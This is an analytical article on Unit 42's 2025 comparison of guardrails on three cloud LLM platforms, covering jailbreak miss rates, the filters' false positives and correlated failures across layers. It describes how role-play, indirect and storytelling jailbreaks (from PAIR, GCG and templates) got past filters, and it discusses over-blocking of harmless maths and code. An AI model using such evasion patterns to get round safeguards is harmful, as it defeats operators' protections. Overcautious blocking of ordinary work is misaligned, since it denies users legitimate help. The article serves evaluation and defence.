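# Unit 42's 2025 comparison of the guardrails on three cloud AI platforms

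## What Unit 42 tested and how

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Cloud companies rent LLMs to businesses and usually add guardrails, which are filters outside the model that can block a prompt or response if it breaks the service's rules on subjects such as violence, hate speech and crime. Some users try to get past these protections with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce content that its training or configuration should withhold.

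Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails of three major cloud platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025). It ran the same 1,123 prompts on each platform, 1,000 harmless and 123 jailbreaks, and counted the harmless prompts that the filters blocked and the jailbreaks that they missed. The team finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the results don't reflect later changes to the filters. The Japanese translation, *市販LLMガードレールの有効性に迫る*, is dated 13 June 2025. A summary on the news aggregator Fast Feed credits the paper to Yongzhe Huang, Nick Bray, Akshata Rao, Yang Ji and Wenjun Hu.

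### The path of a prompt

Suppose a user asks why a Python loop keeps throwing an error. The input filter scans the prompt first. If it finds a violation, the exchange ends before the model sees the prompt. Otherwise the model writes a response, which may be an answer or a refusal. The output filter then scans the response, and the user sees it only if it passes. A jailbreak therefore has to get past the input filter, the model's own tendency to refuse, and the output filter.

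The input filters in the study screen prompts for harmful topics and attempts to override the model's instructions, and customers can add their own blocklists of words and phrases. The output filters screen responses for harmful topics and can also catch personal or confidential data.

Model alignment, as Unit 42 uses the term, is the training that makes the model itself refuse harmful requests. Developers do this with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of responses to steer the model's behaviour. Unlike alignment, a guardrail doesn't change the model, so a company can update or remove the guardrail without retraining.

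A model's refusal and a filter's block can look alike on screen, and the study's own illustration blurs them. In Unit 42's example, a user asks for help breaking into a school's grading system, and the assistant "with guardrails" politely explains why it cannot help, which is how a model refuses. A filter typically replaces the blocked text with a set notice, as AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes for its own product. Counting model refusals as blocks would credit the filters with the effects of the model's training.

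Unit 42 sorted the filters' mistakes into false positives, where a filter blocks harmless content, and false negatives, where a filter lets harmful content through. The labels apply to each filter separately, so if an input filter passes a jailbreak and the model then refuses it, the filter's decision still counts as a false negative, although the user received nothing harmful.

The team ran the 123 jailbreaks twice. In the input-only run, it counted how many jailbreaks the input filters blocked. In the output-only run, it turned the input filters off so that every jailbreak reached the model, and counted how many harmful responses the output filters caught. This measures each filter separately, but a customer would normally have both on at once. Multiplying the two miss rates would not give the combined miss rate, because a disguise that gets past one filter may well get past the other.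 Calculating the combined rate would require results for each prompt, and Unit 42 published only totals and a few examples.

### One model, strictest settings

All three platforms ran the same language model, which is probably the best feature of the design. Models differ a good deal in how readily they refuse, so with a single model the differences between platforms should come mainly from the filters. However, Unit 42 does not report the model's name or version, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), or how many times it sent each prompt.

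Unit 42 turned on every category of content moderation and every defence against prompt attacks, and set each adjustable threshold to its strictest level, to give each platform its best chance of catching harmful content. It left out grounding and relevance checks, which compare a response with reference documents to catch factual errors. Strict thresholds also produce more false positives, so the results show how each filter performs at its strictest setting, not across its full range.

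According to Unit 42, platforms commonly label their strictest guardrail level "low", for low tolerance of risk, and their most relaxed level "high". This fits Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, which grades content by severity. A threshold of "low" is the strictest setting there because it filters content of low, medium and high severity.

Amazon's labels run in the opposite order, with "high" as the strictest setting. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the service grades each statement by confidence, meaning how likely the statement is to be harmful, and that filtering increases with the strength the customer picks, from "none" to "high". The scales also measure different things, so a mild but unmistakable insult would rank low for severity and high for confidence.

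Unit 42 doesn't indicate whether either service was among its three. But a tester who chose the setting labeled "low" on both would run one filter at its strictest and the other at its weakest setting short of off. Unit 42 says it chose "low" where a platform offered low, medium and high, and that this usually means blocking even low-risk content. Its stated aim was the strictest filtering, so it most likely checked what each label did. Outsiders would struggle to spot a mistake, because a filter set too loosely produces the same results as one that is lenient by design.

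Customers who keep the default settings may also get less strict filtering than the team tested. Microsoft, for example, sets the default threshold for hate and violence at medium. Its customers can change the thresholds themselves but need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

### The harmless prompts

The 1,000 harmless prompts came from four public datasets:

- **all-microsoft-python-code**, for requests to review computer code
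- **mu-math**, for mathematics
- **wiki_prompts_9_words_new**, for encyclopedia-style questions
- **fine_art_photography_prompts**, for descriptions of images to generate

Unit 42 calls these everyday queries and gives examples such as a question about the capital of Australia, but some are more complex. One code prompt that a filter blocked was a long script for plotting high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions.

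The mathematics prompts came from μ-MATH, a dataset for testing how well language models grade solutions to university-level problems. Its 1,084 entries come from only 271 problems, an average of four per problem, according to AlphaNeural's *μ-MATH*, a copy of the dataset's description. If Unit 42 did not remove repeats, one problem that triggered a guardrail could count as several false positives. Unit 42 does not say how many prompts it took from each dataset or how it chose them, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate for mathematics or code alone.

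The team also added edge cases, which were harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a request for the history of the War on Drugs or a question about what a software "kill switch" is. These are the most useful prompts in the harmless set because they test whether a filter accounts for context or only detects certain words. But the study does not report how many there were or list them separately in its breakdown of false positives.

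Unit 42 could have used harder harmless prompts to test for false positives. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that supplied the jailbreaks, pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, it pairs a request for a fake-charity business plan with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. Unit 42's prompts about photography and algebra are much easier to tell apart from harmful requests. The study's false positive rates therefore apply mostly to ordinary traffic, and a filter with a low rate could still block a journalist or a fraud investigator.

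### The 123 jailbreaks

Every jailbreak in the study is single-turn: the whole attack is in one message. Unit 42 says it started from the benchmark's "original 300 prompts" and kept the 123 that had already worked, according to human evaluators.

Unit 42 almost certainly chose its 123 attacks from 200 jailbreak prompts in a set that Chao and colleagues used to compare six automatic judges of whether a response was harmful. That set has 300 items: the 200 jailbreak prompts, with the responses they had drawn, and 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak items, agreed about 95% of the time, and settled the rest by majority vote. The judge set fits the description of 300 prompts much better than the benchmark's main list, which has 100 harmful requests and their 100 harmless partners. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists 500 rows in all, the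 combined size of the main list and the judge set.

The paper does not print how many of those 200 succeeded, but its error rates are enough to work it out. Call the number of successes $P$. The weakest judge, a simple text-matching rule, agreed with the experts on 56.0% of the 300 items, so it made 132 errors. It missed 9.1% of the successes and wrongly flagged 64.2% of everything else:

$$0.091P + 0.642(300 - P) = 132$$

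This gives $P \approx 110$, which reproduces the published rates for all six judges to within a tenth of a percentage point. A total of 123 does not fit, because the best judge missed 5.5% of successes. That rate matches 6 misses out of 110, but no whole number of misses out of 123 rounds to it.

That leaves 13 prompts unexplained. Unit 42 does not state its selection rule, but it may have kept any prompt that at least one of the three experts had marked as a success, and the experts disagreed often enough to make this possible. If it did, most of the experts thought that up to 13 of the 123 prompts had failed. Unit 42 also writes in one passage that it "crafted" ten of the role-play prompts, which is an odd word for prompts taken from a benchmark.

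An appendix by Chao and colleagues gives the origin of the 200 attacks:

| Method | How it makes a jailbreak | Prompts | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model writes and revises the prompt | 100 | Vicuna |
| GCG | An optimiser adds a string of odd-looking text to the request | 50 | Vicuna |
| Template with random search | A fixed template plus an ending found by trial and error | 50 | 10 Vicuna, 10 Mistral, 20 Llama-2, 10 Llama-3 |

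160 of the 200 prompts targeted Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023 that was easy to jailbreak. On the benchmark's main list, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna for 69% of the requests and against Llama-2 for none. "Previously successful" therefore mostly means successful against a weakly defended model, which is poor evidence that the same prompt would have worked on whatever model Unit 42 was running.

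The attacks were also more than five months old when testing ended in March 2025, since Hugging Face dates the last update of the data to 26 September 2024. Chao and colleagues had shared their jailbreaks with leading AI companies before publishing, and they hoped developers would train models on them. They report that after the release, GCG's success rate against OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A filter's developer could also have trained on these prompts, in which case a block would show only that the filter recognized prompts from its training. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench*, an entry in a database of AI measurements, now lists the benchmark as saturated.

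Even with fresh prompts, the test would have a deeper problem. Chao and colleagues, who created the benchmark, argue that a proper test of a defence needs adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to the particular defence they face. Jailbreaks made against an undefended model and then reused give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because an attacker who can try anything can use every prompt on the list and may do far better with others. A high block rate on the 123 prompts is therefore a best case for the filters Unit 42 tested. The misses are firmer evidence, because they show that an attacker can get past a filter by copying a public prompt from 2024.

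In the comparison of judges, the six candidates agreed with the experts between 56% and 91% of the time, so the choice of judge can change a result a great deal. Unit 42 does not explain who or what decided which responses in its study were harmful. It found only a handful of harmful responses that got through on each platform, so a few different verdicts would change those counts noticeably.

### What the missing names hide

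Unit 42 anonymised the platforms to avoid bias for or against particular providers. PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* reported at the end of 2024 that Unit 42 had also anonymised the models in its earlier work on a jailbreak technique. The 2025 study does not link any company to Platforms 1, 2 or 3. Fast Feed's summary could give a different impression because it mentions OpenAI, Azure and Google when introducing the subject.

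Because the study does not name the platforms, customers cannot tell whether the weakest input filter it found is the one they pay for. Outside researchers cannot rerun the prompts on the same services or look up what "low" meant on each in early 2025, and no one can check whether a provider has since fixed the faults.

The missing model name may matter even more. A jailbreak that passes an input filter still has to get past the model's alignment, so the amount of harmful text that reaches an output filter depends on how well that one model refuses. With a more compliant model, the same output filters would have had more harmful responses to catch, and perhaps quite different ones.

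## Input filters: harmless prompts blocked and jailbreaks missed

Platform 2's input filter had the best results, blocking 112 of the 123 jailbreaks and only 6 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Platform 3 caught about as many jailbreaks but also blocked more than one in eight harmless prompts. Platform 1 blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed about half the jailbreaks.

| | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) | 95% interval for jailbreaks blocked |
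|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 44–61% |
| Platform 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 85–95% |
| Platform 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (93%) | 87–96% |

Unit 42 published the counts without uncertainty estimates. The intervals in the last column, calculated from those counts, show roughly how much each detection rate might vary if the test were repeated with 123 similar jailbreaks.

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but it blocked 131 harmless prompts while Platform 2 blocked 6. The two extra jailbreaks could easily be luck, since the intervals overlap almost entirely. Both filters screened the same prompts, so only the prompts they disagreed on can show a difference between them. At best, Platform 3 caught every jailbreak that Platform 2 caught, plus two more. Both disagreements would then favor Platform 3, but two coin tosses land the same way half the time.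 The gap in false positives is too large to be luck, so the test shows that the platforms differ in false positives but not that they differ in detection.

Platforms 1 and 2 clearly differ in detection rate, but their false positive counts, 1 and 6, are only weak evidence that Platform 2 blocks harmless prompts more often. Platform 2 allowed the one harmless prompt that Platform 1 blocked, so the two disagreed on seven harmless prompts, and Platform 2 was wrong about six of them. If each platform were equally likely to be wrong when they disagreed, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur one time in eight.

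The intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every jailbreak as a separate case. Up to 50 of the jailbreaks share one template, and a filter that recognizes the template may block all of them.

### Two figures that don't add up

If Platform 1 blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreaks, it missed 58, but the article's breakdown of the misses lists only 51. This doesn't look like a typing error, because the article gives the 65 blocked as "53%" and remarks that the filter missed nearly half of the attacks, yet it gives the 51 missed as "about 41%". Unit 42 doesn't explain the seven missing prompts. If 51 is the right number, Platform 1 blocked 72 jailbreaks, or 59%, which is still far fewer than either of the other two platforms blocked.

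Platform 3's false positive rate appears as 13.1% in most places and once as 14.0%. The counts for each prompt type add up to 131 out of 1,000, so 14.0% is almost certainly the mistake.

### Which harmless prompts the filters blocked

All seven false positives on Platforms 1 and 2 were requests to review code. Platform 3 blocked 95 mathematics prompts, 25 code prompts, 6 encyclopedia-style questions and 5 image descriptions.

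The counts don't establish that Platform 3 did worst on mathematics, because the number of prompts of each type is unpublished. If the team used 250 of each, Platform 3 blocked 38% of the mathematics prompts and 10% of the code prompts. If it used 600 mathematics prompts and 100 code prompts, Platform 3 blocked a higher share of the code prompts (25%) than of the mathematics prompts (16%).

Some comparisons hold whatever the mix of harmless prompts was. Platform 3 blocked 25 code prompts, while Platform 2 blocked 6 from the same set. Excluding mathematics, Platform 3 blocked 36 harmless prompts and Platform 2 blocked 6. At most 905 of the harmless prompts were not about mathematics, so Platform 3's false positive rate on those was at least about 4%. False positives would therefore have been a problem even for a customer whose users never ask about mathematics.

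Unit 42 describes the mathematics prompts as "simple math", but they come from *U-MATH*, a collection of problems from university courses. When compiling it, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) tried to remove problems that were mostly calculation, and their reviewers judged only 4.3% of the full collection to be at high-school level. Platform 3 was still wrong to block such prompts, but the result doesn't mean that it would block simple arithmetic such as long division.

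Because the dataset repeats its problems, as few as 24 distinct problems could account for all 95 blocks. Each entry also contains a solution written by a language model, and it's unclear whether the team sent the solution along with the problem, which would have made the prompt much longer.

### Keywords and formats as an explanation

Unit 42 suggests that "certain code-related keywords or formats" triggered the filters, perhaps because a harmless snippet looked like an exploit, but it did not test this. A simple test would be to change one feature of a blocked prompt at a time, such as renaming a suspicious variable or describing the code in plain English, and send it again. The article also doesn't report which harm category or prompt-attack defence blocked each prompt, which would help explain the blocks.

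The harmless set included decoys such as the question about a software "kill switch". The only harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were code prompts, so both platforms must have allowed every decoy outside that category. This is evidence against crude word matching on those platforms, although there may have been too few decoys to prove much. On Platform 3, code keywords can't explain the largest group of false positives, which was mathematics.

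Some filters do rely too heavily on keywords. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on NotInject, a dataset of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. The guard model Granite blocked 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while ShieldGemma blocked none. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the creators of NotInject attribute the fault to shortcut learning, in which a filter learns during training to treat certain words as signs of an attack. Running the same test on the three cloud platforms would show whether they share the fault.

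Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found more direct evidence that format matters. Liu tested detectors for prompt injection, instructions that an outsider plants in material a model will read. A detector called PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless excerpts from README files, the documents that introduce a piece of software. When Liu stripped out the markup, such as HTML tables and links, the rate fell to 5.6%, and another detector's rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Format alone can therefore cause most of a filter's false positives on a given kind of text.

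Liu argues that detectors work best on text whose form resembles their training examples. This could explain Platform 3's errors if its developers trained the filter mostly on ordinary conversation, since long scripts and pages of formulas would both differ from those examples. But this is a guess about a closed commercial product, and Liu tested only detectors that researchers can download.

Filters can be useful without blocking mathematics and code. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that blocked no prompts in one code dataset and one mathematics dataset, and *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a similar result for its own method. Both tests used school-level mathematics, which is easier than Unit 42's. Platform 2 is better evidence because it allowed all 95 mathematics prompts that Platform 3 blocked and still caught 91% of the jailbreaks.

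### Which jailbreaks the filters missed

Unit 42 sorted the missed jailbreaks into three styles. Role play gives the model a character or a fictional situation, an indirect request hints at something harmful without stating it, and storytelling asks for harmful material as part of a narrative. Platform 1 missed 42 role-play prompts, 7 indirect requests and 2 storytelling prompts. Platform 2 missed 10 role-play prompts and 1 indirect request, and Platform 3 missed 7 role-play prompts and 2 indirect requests. At least one jailbreak, a role-play prompt about building location tracking into an app without its users' consent, got past all three filters. Most of the misses did no harm, because the model itself refused or gave a safe answer.

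Unit 42 concludes that role play was effective at fooling the filters on every platform. Role play makes up 82%, 91% and 78% of the listed misses on Platforms 1, 2 and 3, but those shares are hard to interpret because Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 123 jailbreaks used role play. The benchmark doesn't provide that count either, since Chao and colleagues sorted their prompts by the method that produced them, not by style. If 101 of the 123 (82%) used role play, Platform 1 missed role-play prompts at the same rate as the others. The shares are also similar for a weak filter and two much stronger ones, as one would expect if role play made up most of the set.

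If the team gave each prompt the same label on every platform, the set contained at least the 42 role-play prompts that Platform 1 missed. Platform 2 missed 10 role-play prompts and Platform 3 missed 7, so their miss rates for role play were at most about 24% and 17%. Role play may have been a serious weakness of Platform 1, but the other two filters blocked most of it.

Unit 42 also says that the disguises "likely exploited the filters' reliance on keyword matching or explicit policy phrase detection". Unit 42 inferred this from the prompts that got through, and the study contains no experiment to support it. The explanation fits the indirect requests well, since they deliberately avoid alarming words. It fits role play less well, because a role-play prompt can name the harmful thing openly, as the article's example does with a bomb. A filter that relied on words alone should have caught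 prompts like that and blocked some of the decoys too.

The filters may instead classify the whole text by its apparent purpose, so a fictional frame makes a harmful request look like creative writing. If so, a longer list of forbidden phrases would do little, though it might help a filter that matches words.

Chao and colleagues generated their jailbreaks from a list of plain harmful requests, so a tester could distinguish between the explanations by sending each request both plainly and in its role-play version. If a filter blocked the plain request but allowed a role-play version containing the same words, missing keywords could not explain the failure. The experiment would also measure how much role play helps an attacker.

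### What the error rates would mean in real traffic

Jailbreaks made up 11% of the test set, probably a far larger share than most services receive. In the test, 112 of Platform 2's 118 blocks were correct (95%), as were 114 of Platform 3's 245 (47%). These percentages would probably be lower in practice, because with fewer jailbreaks to catch, a filter would make fewer correct blocks but still block about as many harmless prompts.

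Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are then harmful and 99,900 are harmless. Applying the rates from the test gives these results (our calculation):

- Platform 1 stops about 53 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, so 35% of its blocks are correct.
- Platform 2 stops about 91 harmful prompts and 599 harmless ones, so 13% are correct.
- Platform 3 stops about 93 harmful prompts and 13,087 harmless ones, so 0.7% are correct.

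Platform 3 would block about 140 harmless prompts for every harmful one. It would block one or two more harmful prompts than Platform 2, but also about 12,500 more harmless ones. About one prompt in eight would have to be harmful for half of Platform 3's blocks to be correct.

Researchers who build detectors call this the base-rate problem. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes a very low false positive rate essential, and they doubt that any model provider would want a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use. Platform 3's false positive rate was more than four times that. *PromptShield* is about prompt injection, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks.

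A filter can be useful even if only a small share of its blocks are correct, because one missed jailbreak could do more damage than many blocked questions about calculus. A company that handles dangerous material might therefore accept the wrong blocks. But Platform 3 caught only two more of the 123 jailbreaks than Platform 2 did, which is a weak reason to choose it.

The example assumes that real traffic resembles the test set. Platform 3 might perform even worse for a tutoring service than it does in the example, and would probably perform better for a shop's customer-service bot. Detection rates could also be higher or lower, since many real harmful requests are plain and easier to recognize than a jailbreak, but a determined attacker would write new prompts.

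The figure for Platform 1 is especially uncertain because it depends on a single blocked prompt. With 1 false positive in 1,000, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.56%. In the example, the share of blocks that are correct would range from 75% at the low end of that interval to 9% at the high end.

### One setting per platform

A filter usually gives each prompt a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless prompts. A curve of the detection rate against the false positive rate shows this trade-off at every threshold.

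Jacob and colleagues show how much the threshold affects the results of PromptGuard, a detector from Meta. At its default threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks in their test and blocked 2.9% of the harmless prompts. Raising the threshold lowered these figures to 17.0% and 1.8%, and raising it again lowered them to 12.8% and 1.0%. A tester who tried only one of these settings could report any of the three pairs as PromptGuard's performance.

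Unit 42 tested each platform only at its strictest setting, so its results don't show how many jailbreaks each would miss, or how many harmless prompts it would block, at looser settings. At a looser setting, Platform 3 might match Platform 2. If many of its false positives scored just above the blocking threshold, raising the threshold slightly would let them through along with only a few more jailbreaks. But Platform 3 might also do much worse, as PromptGuard did when it cut its false positives by about two thirds and lost nearly half of its detections.

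If Unit 42 did test Platform 1's filter at its strictest setting, customers could not have caught more of these jailbreaks by turning the filter up. They would have needed custom blocklists or a second filter.

Jacob and colleagues recommend comparing filters at the same low false positive rate, such as 1%, as does Liu. A cloud customer may not be able to match that rate exactly if the platform offers only a few levels of strictness. But with three levels per platform, running the same prompts at the two looser levels would have taken fewer than 7,000 extra prompts and would probably have shown whether Platform 3 has a worse filter than Platform 2 or just a stricter top setting. Testing each harm category separately would also have been useful. If a single category caused most of the mathematics blocks, a customer could loosen only that one.

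## Output filters and the model's own refusals

When Unit 42 tested the output filters with the input filters off, the model itself stopped 109 of the 123 jailbreaks (89%) on every platform, usually with a plain refusal. That left 14 harmful responses for each output filter to catch.

| | Harmful responses | Caught by output filter | Reached the user | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
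| Platform 1 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 64% | 39–84% |
| Platform 2 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 93% | 69–99% |
| Platform 3 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 57% | 33–79% |

The last two columns are our calculation from the published counts.

A count of exactly 109 on all three platforms is a little surprising, even with the same model, because language models often vary their answers between runs. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of seven safeguards stacked around one model, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) repeated 700 prompts with random sampling turned off and still got different text for about 6% of them. Few of those changes would turn a refusal into a harmful answer, so the three counts could match by chance. Unit 42 may also have generated the responses once and run each filter on the same set. Either way, the 14 harmful responses were probably much the same on each platform.

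### Two sets of figures for the same filters

An earlier table in the article lists only 2, 1 and 0 blocks by the output filters on Platforms 1, 2 and 3, at most 1.6% of the 123 jailbreaks. Unit 42 comments on the "very low blocking rates". The counts of 9, 13 and 8 appear only in a later table.

The earlier table most likely counts only jailbreaks that got past the input filter. Unit 42 introduces the figures by describing such cases, but it also says it tested the output filters with the input filters off. It never states that the two tables count different things.

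On this reading, 2 of Platform 1's 9 blocks were responses to prompts that its input filter had missed, and the input filter would have stopped the other 7 prompts anyway. Platform 3's input filter would likewise have stopped the prompts behind all 8 of its blocks. Platform 2 fits less well, because the earlier table shows one block there. The article says that the model refused or answered safely whenever a prompt got past Platform 2's input filter, so there should have been nothing harmful to block.

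In the later table, Platform 2's output filter blocked 13 responses, which is 11% of the jailbreak prompts but 93% of the harmful responses. The 11% is low mostly because the model often refused, leaving few harmful responses to catch. The share of harmful responses caught is therefore the better measure of an output filter.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a more extreme example in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They attacked several models with PAIR jailbreaks and ran the same OpenAI moderation filter on all the responses. The filter flagged 2% of the responses from Llama-2, against which 25% of the attacks succeeded, and 78% of those from Mistral, against which 94% succeeded.

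### Why 14 responses cannot rank the platforms

With only 14 harmful responses, one different decision changes a catch rate by seven percentage points. The intervals in the table all overlap, and Platforms 1 and 3 differ by one response.

Platform 2 looks better than the others, but the evidence is weak. Its one miss was a request for destructive code padded with odd technical text, and Platform 3's six misses all involved role play. If the 14 responses were the same on Platforms 2 and 3, the two filters disagreed on seven, and Platform 2's was right on six. Two equally good filters would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. The split with Platform 1 is five to one, which is even weaker evidence.

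The descriptions of the missed prompts also suggest that Platforms 1 and 3 had three misses in common, in which the model played a security expert, a blogger and a wealthy trader. Neither missed the prompt that Platform 2 missed, so none of the 14 responses seems to have got past all three filters.

Unit 42 did not explain how it decided what counted as harmful, which adds more uncertainty. Platform 1's misses include a short story about insider trading and instructions for a smoke bomb for a science class, and reasonable people could disagree about both. Automatic judges are also inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly sent identical text to the same judge, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of the pairs they compared. At that rate, about six verdicts would change across 123 responses, as many as Platform 3's misses.

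Some of the misses may also come from gaps in coverage. The article lists hate speech, harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm as the main subjects the output filters screen for. A story about insider trading fits none of these, so a filter could correctly identify its subject and still have no rule against it.

### Results with the input filter on

The most useful figure for customers is the number of jailbreaks that got past every safeguard. Unit 42 reports that the jailbreak prompts the platforms' input filters missed led to five harmful answers on Platform 1 and none on Platforms 2 and 3.

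The article doesn't make clear whether the output filter was on when the team counted the five harmful answers. If it was on, all five reached the user. If it was off, the two answers listed as blocked in the earlier table may be among these five, in which case only three would have reached a user with both filters running.

Unit 42 also writes that six prompts "successfully circumvented all of Platform 3's defenses". This can't be right, because the input filter was off in that run, and the six got past only the model and the output filter. Unit 42 reports that none of the prompts Platform 3's input filter missed led to a harmful answer, so the filter should have stopped all six had it been on.

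One of the six prompts, a request for location tracking without users' consent, is hard to fit into that account. The role-play prompt that the article shows getting past every platform's input filter also asked for such tracking. If they are the same prompt, at least one jailbreak should have got through Platform 3 with everything switched on. In the example, the model offers to explain the tracking only "in a general sense", so Unit 42 may have judged the response harmless in one run and harmful in the other. Or the team may have used two different prompts on the same subject.

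### Harmless responses blocked

Unit 42's main table shows that the output filters blocked two responses to the 1,000 harmless prompts on Platform 2 and none on Platforms 1 and 3. Unit 42 attributes this to the harmless prompts drawing harmless answers. The result therefore gives little indication of how the filters would treat a frank answer to a question about drug overdoses or war crimes.

Platform 2's two blocks remain unexplained. The main table lists them as false positives, but according to a later passage, the filter flagged only one response, which really was harmful. The same passage lists two justified blocks on Platform 1 and none on Platform 3. The counts for all three platforms match the earlier jailbreak table, so the passage may have mixed jailbreak results into a discussion of harmless prompts. If so, it doesn't concern the two blocked responses, and Platform 2's false positive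 rate on output stays at 0.2%.

With both filters on, a customer would therefore lose about as many harmless exchanges as with the input filter alone. Some combinations of safeguards block more harmless requests together than they do separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. When each safeguard ran separately, 60% of the requests went unanswered under at least one of them. When all seven ran together, 83% went unanswered, because some of the safeguards changed how the model responded.

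### How much credit the model deserves

Unit 42 calls alignment "a robust first line of defense". The model stopped 109 of 123 jailbreaks and looks like the strongest layer next to the output filters, which each had only 14 harmful responses to stop. The input filters are a fairer comparison because they faced the same 123 jailbreaks. They stopped 112 on Platform 2 and 114 on Platform 3, slightly more than the model, which was clearly stronger only on Platform 1.

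Some of the 109 may also be due to luck. Many of the jailbreaks contained text that an optimiser had tuned to a different model, and such text may confuse a model into giving a useless answer without detecting any danger. Unit 42 says some responses to jailbreaks were harmless without being refusals, but it doesn't count them separately.

Models can also refuse harmless prompts, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 1,000 in its test the model refused. A model that stops most jailbreaks by refusing anything suspicious would therefore look excellent in Unit 42's table. When Chao and colleagues sent their 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics to two models, Llama-2 refused more than 60% and Vicuna refused 9%.

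The biggest problem is that the figure comes from a single model, and another model might refuse far less often. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a US government evaluation from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. If Unit 42's model had answered 94% of the jailbreaks, each output filter would have received about 116 harmful responses. At the catch rates in the table, about 41 would have reached the user on Platform 1, 8 on Platform 2 and 50 on Platform 3.

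Those catch rates might not hold for another model. In the PAIR tests by Xin and colleagues, OpenAI's filter caught at most 8% of Llama-2's harmful responses but at least 77% of Mistral's, by our calculation. They observe that the jailbreaks that worked on well-defended models tended to be stealthier, in both the prompt and the response. Unit 42's 14 harmful responses came from a model that refused most of the time, so they may have been harder to spot than those of a less well-defended model.

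Even retraining the same model could change which prompts succeed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried 91 attack templates on each of 150 small models, some of which differed only in the random starting point of their training. When they repeated the initial training with a new starting point, the same template worked best on both models in only 27% of comparisons.

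The age of the jailbreaks probably helped the model as well. In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the security firm Superagent, none of the stored prompts from the same benchmark worked on Kimi K2.6. An AI agent that adapted its attacks to the model then succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts, although this second test also counted harmful text in the model's reasoning. However, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a model can refuse every plain harmful request and still comply with an old public jailbreak.

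### Why the miss rates don't multiply

Suppose one filter misses 10% of jailbreaks and another also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if both miss the same prompts, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. Most real combinations fall somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for two layers that see the same prompts:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

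Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. When $\rho$ is zero, the combined miss rate is $p_1 p_2$.

Platform 1's input filter missed 58 of the 123 jailbreaks (47%), by the article's main count. In the output-only run, 5 (4%) got past the model and the output filter. If the failures were unrelated, multiplying these rates predicts that about 2.4 of the 123 would get past all three layers. If five did, every prompt that got past the later layers also got past the input filter, which would happen only about one time in fifty with unrelated failures. The correlation would be just 0.22, the highest value possible when two miss rates are so far apart. If only three got through, the result is close to what multiplication predicts. Platforms 2 and 3 don't help determine whether the failures are related, because multiplication predicts less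 than one prompt for each, and Unit 42 reports none.

Studies that recorded every layer's decision on every case give clearer evidence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When Yang paired one of the judges with a list of fixed text-matching rules, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

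The result suggests that a second layer helps more if it works differently from the first, though it comes from agent actions rather than jailbreaks, and nobody was adapting attacks to the checks. Improving one layer may not improve the combination at all. Yang added rules that cut the list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing new that a panel of three judges had missed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did adapt their attacks. They first attacked six safeguards around Vicuna one at a time, and 47% of the harmful requests got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The 47% figure was therefore too low as an estimate for the combined safeguards, even though it allowed for shared failures.

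The results of different safeguards are correlated partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. This explained 71% of the correlation between pairs of safeguards on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily. Role play could have a similar effect on the cloud platforms. If a fictional frame gets a request past the input filter, the model may answer with a story, and the output filter then has to detect the harm in that story.

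## How the study was received and what other tests found

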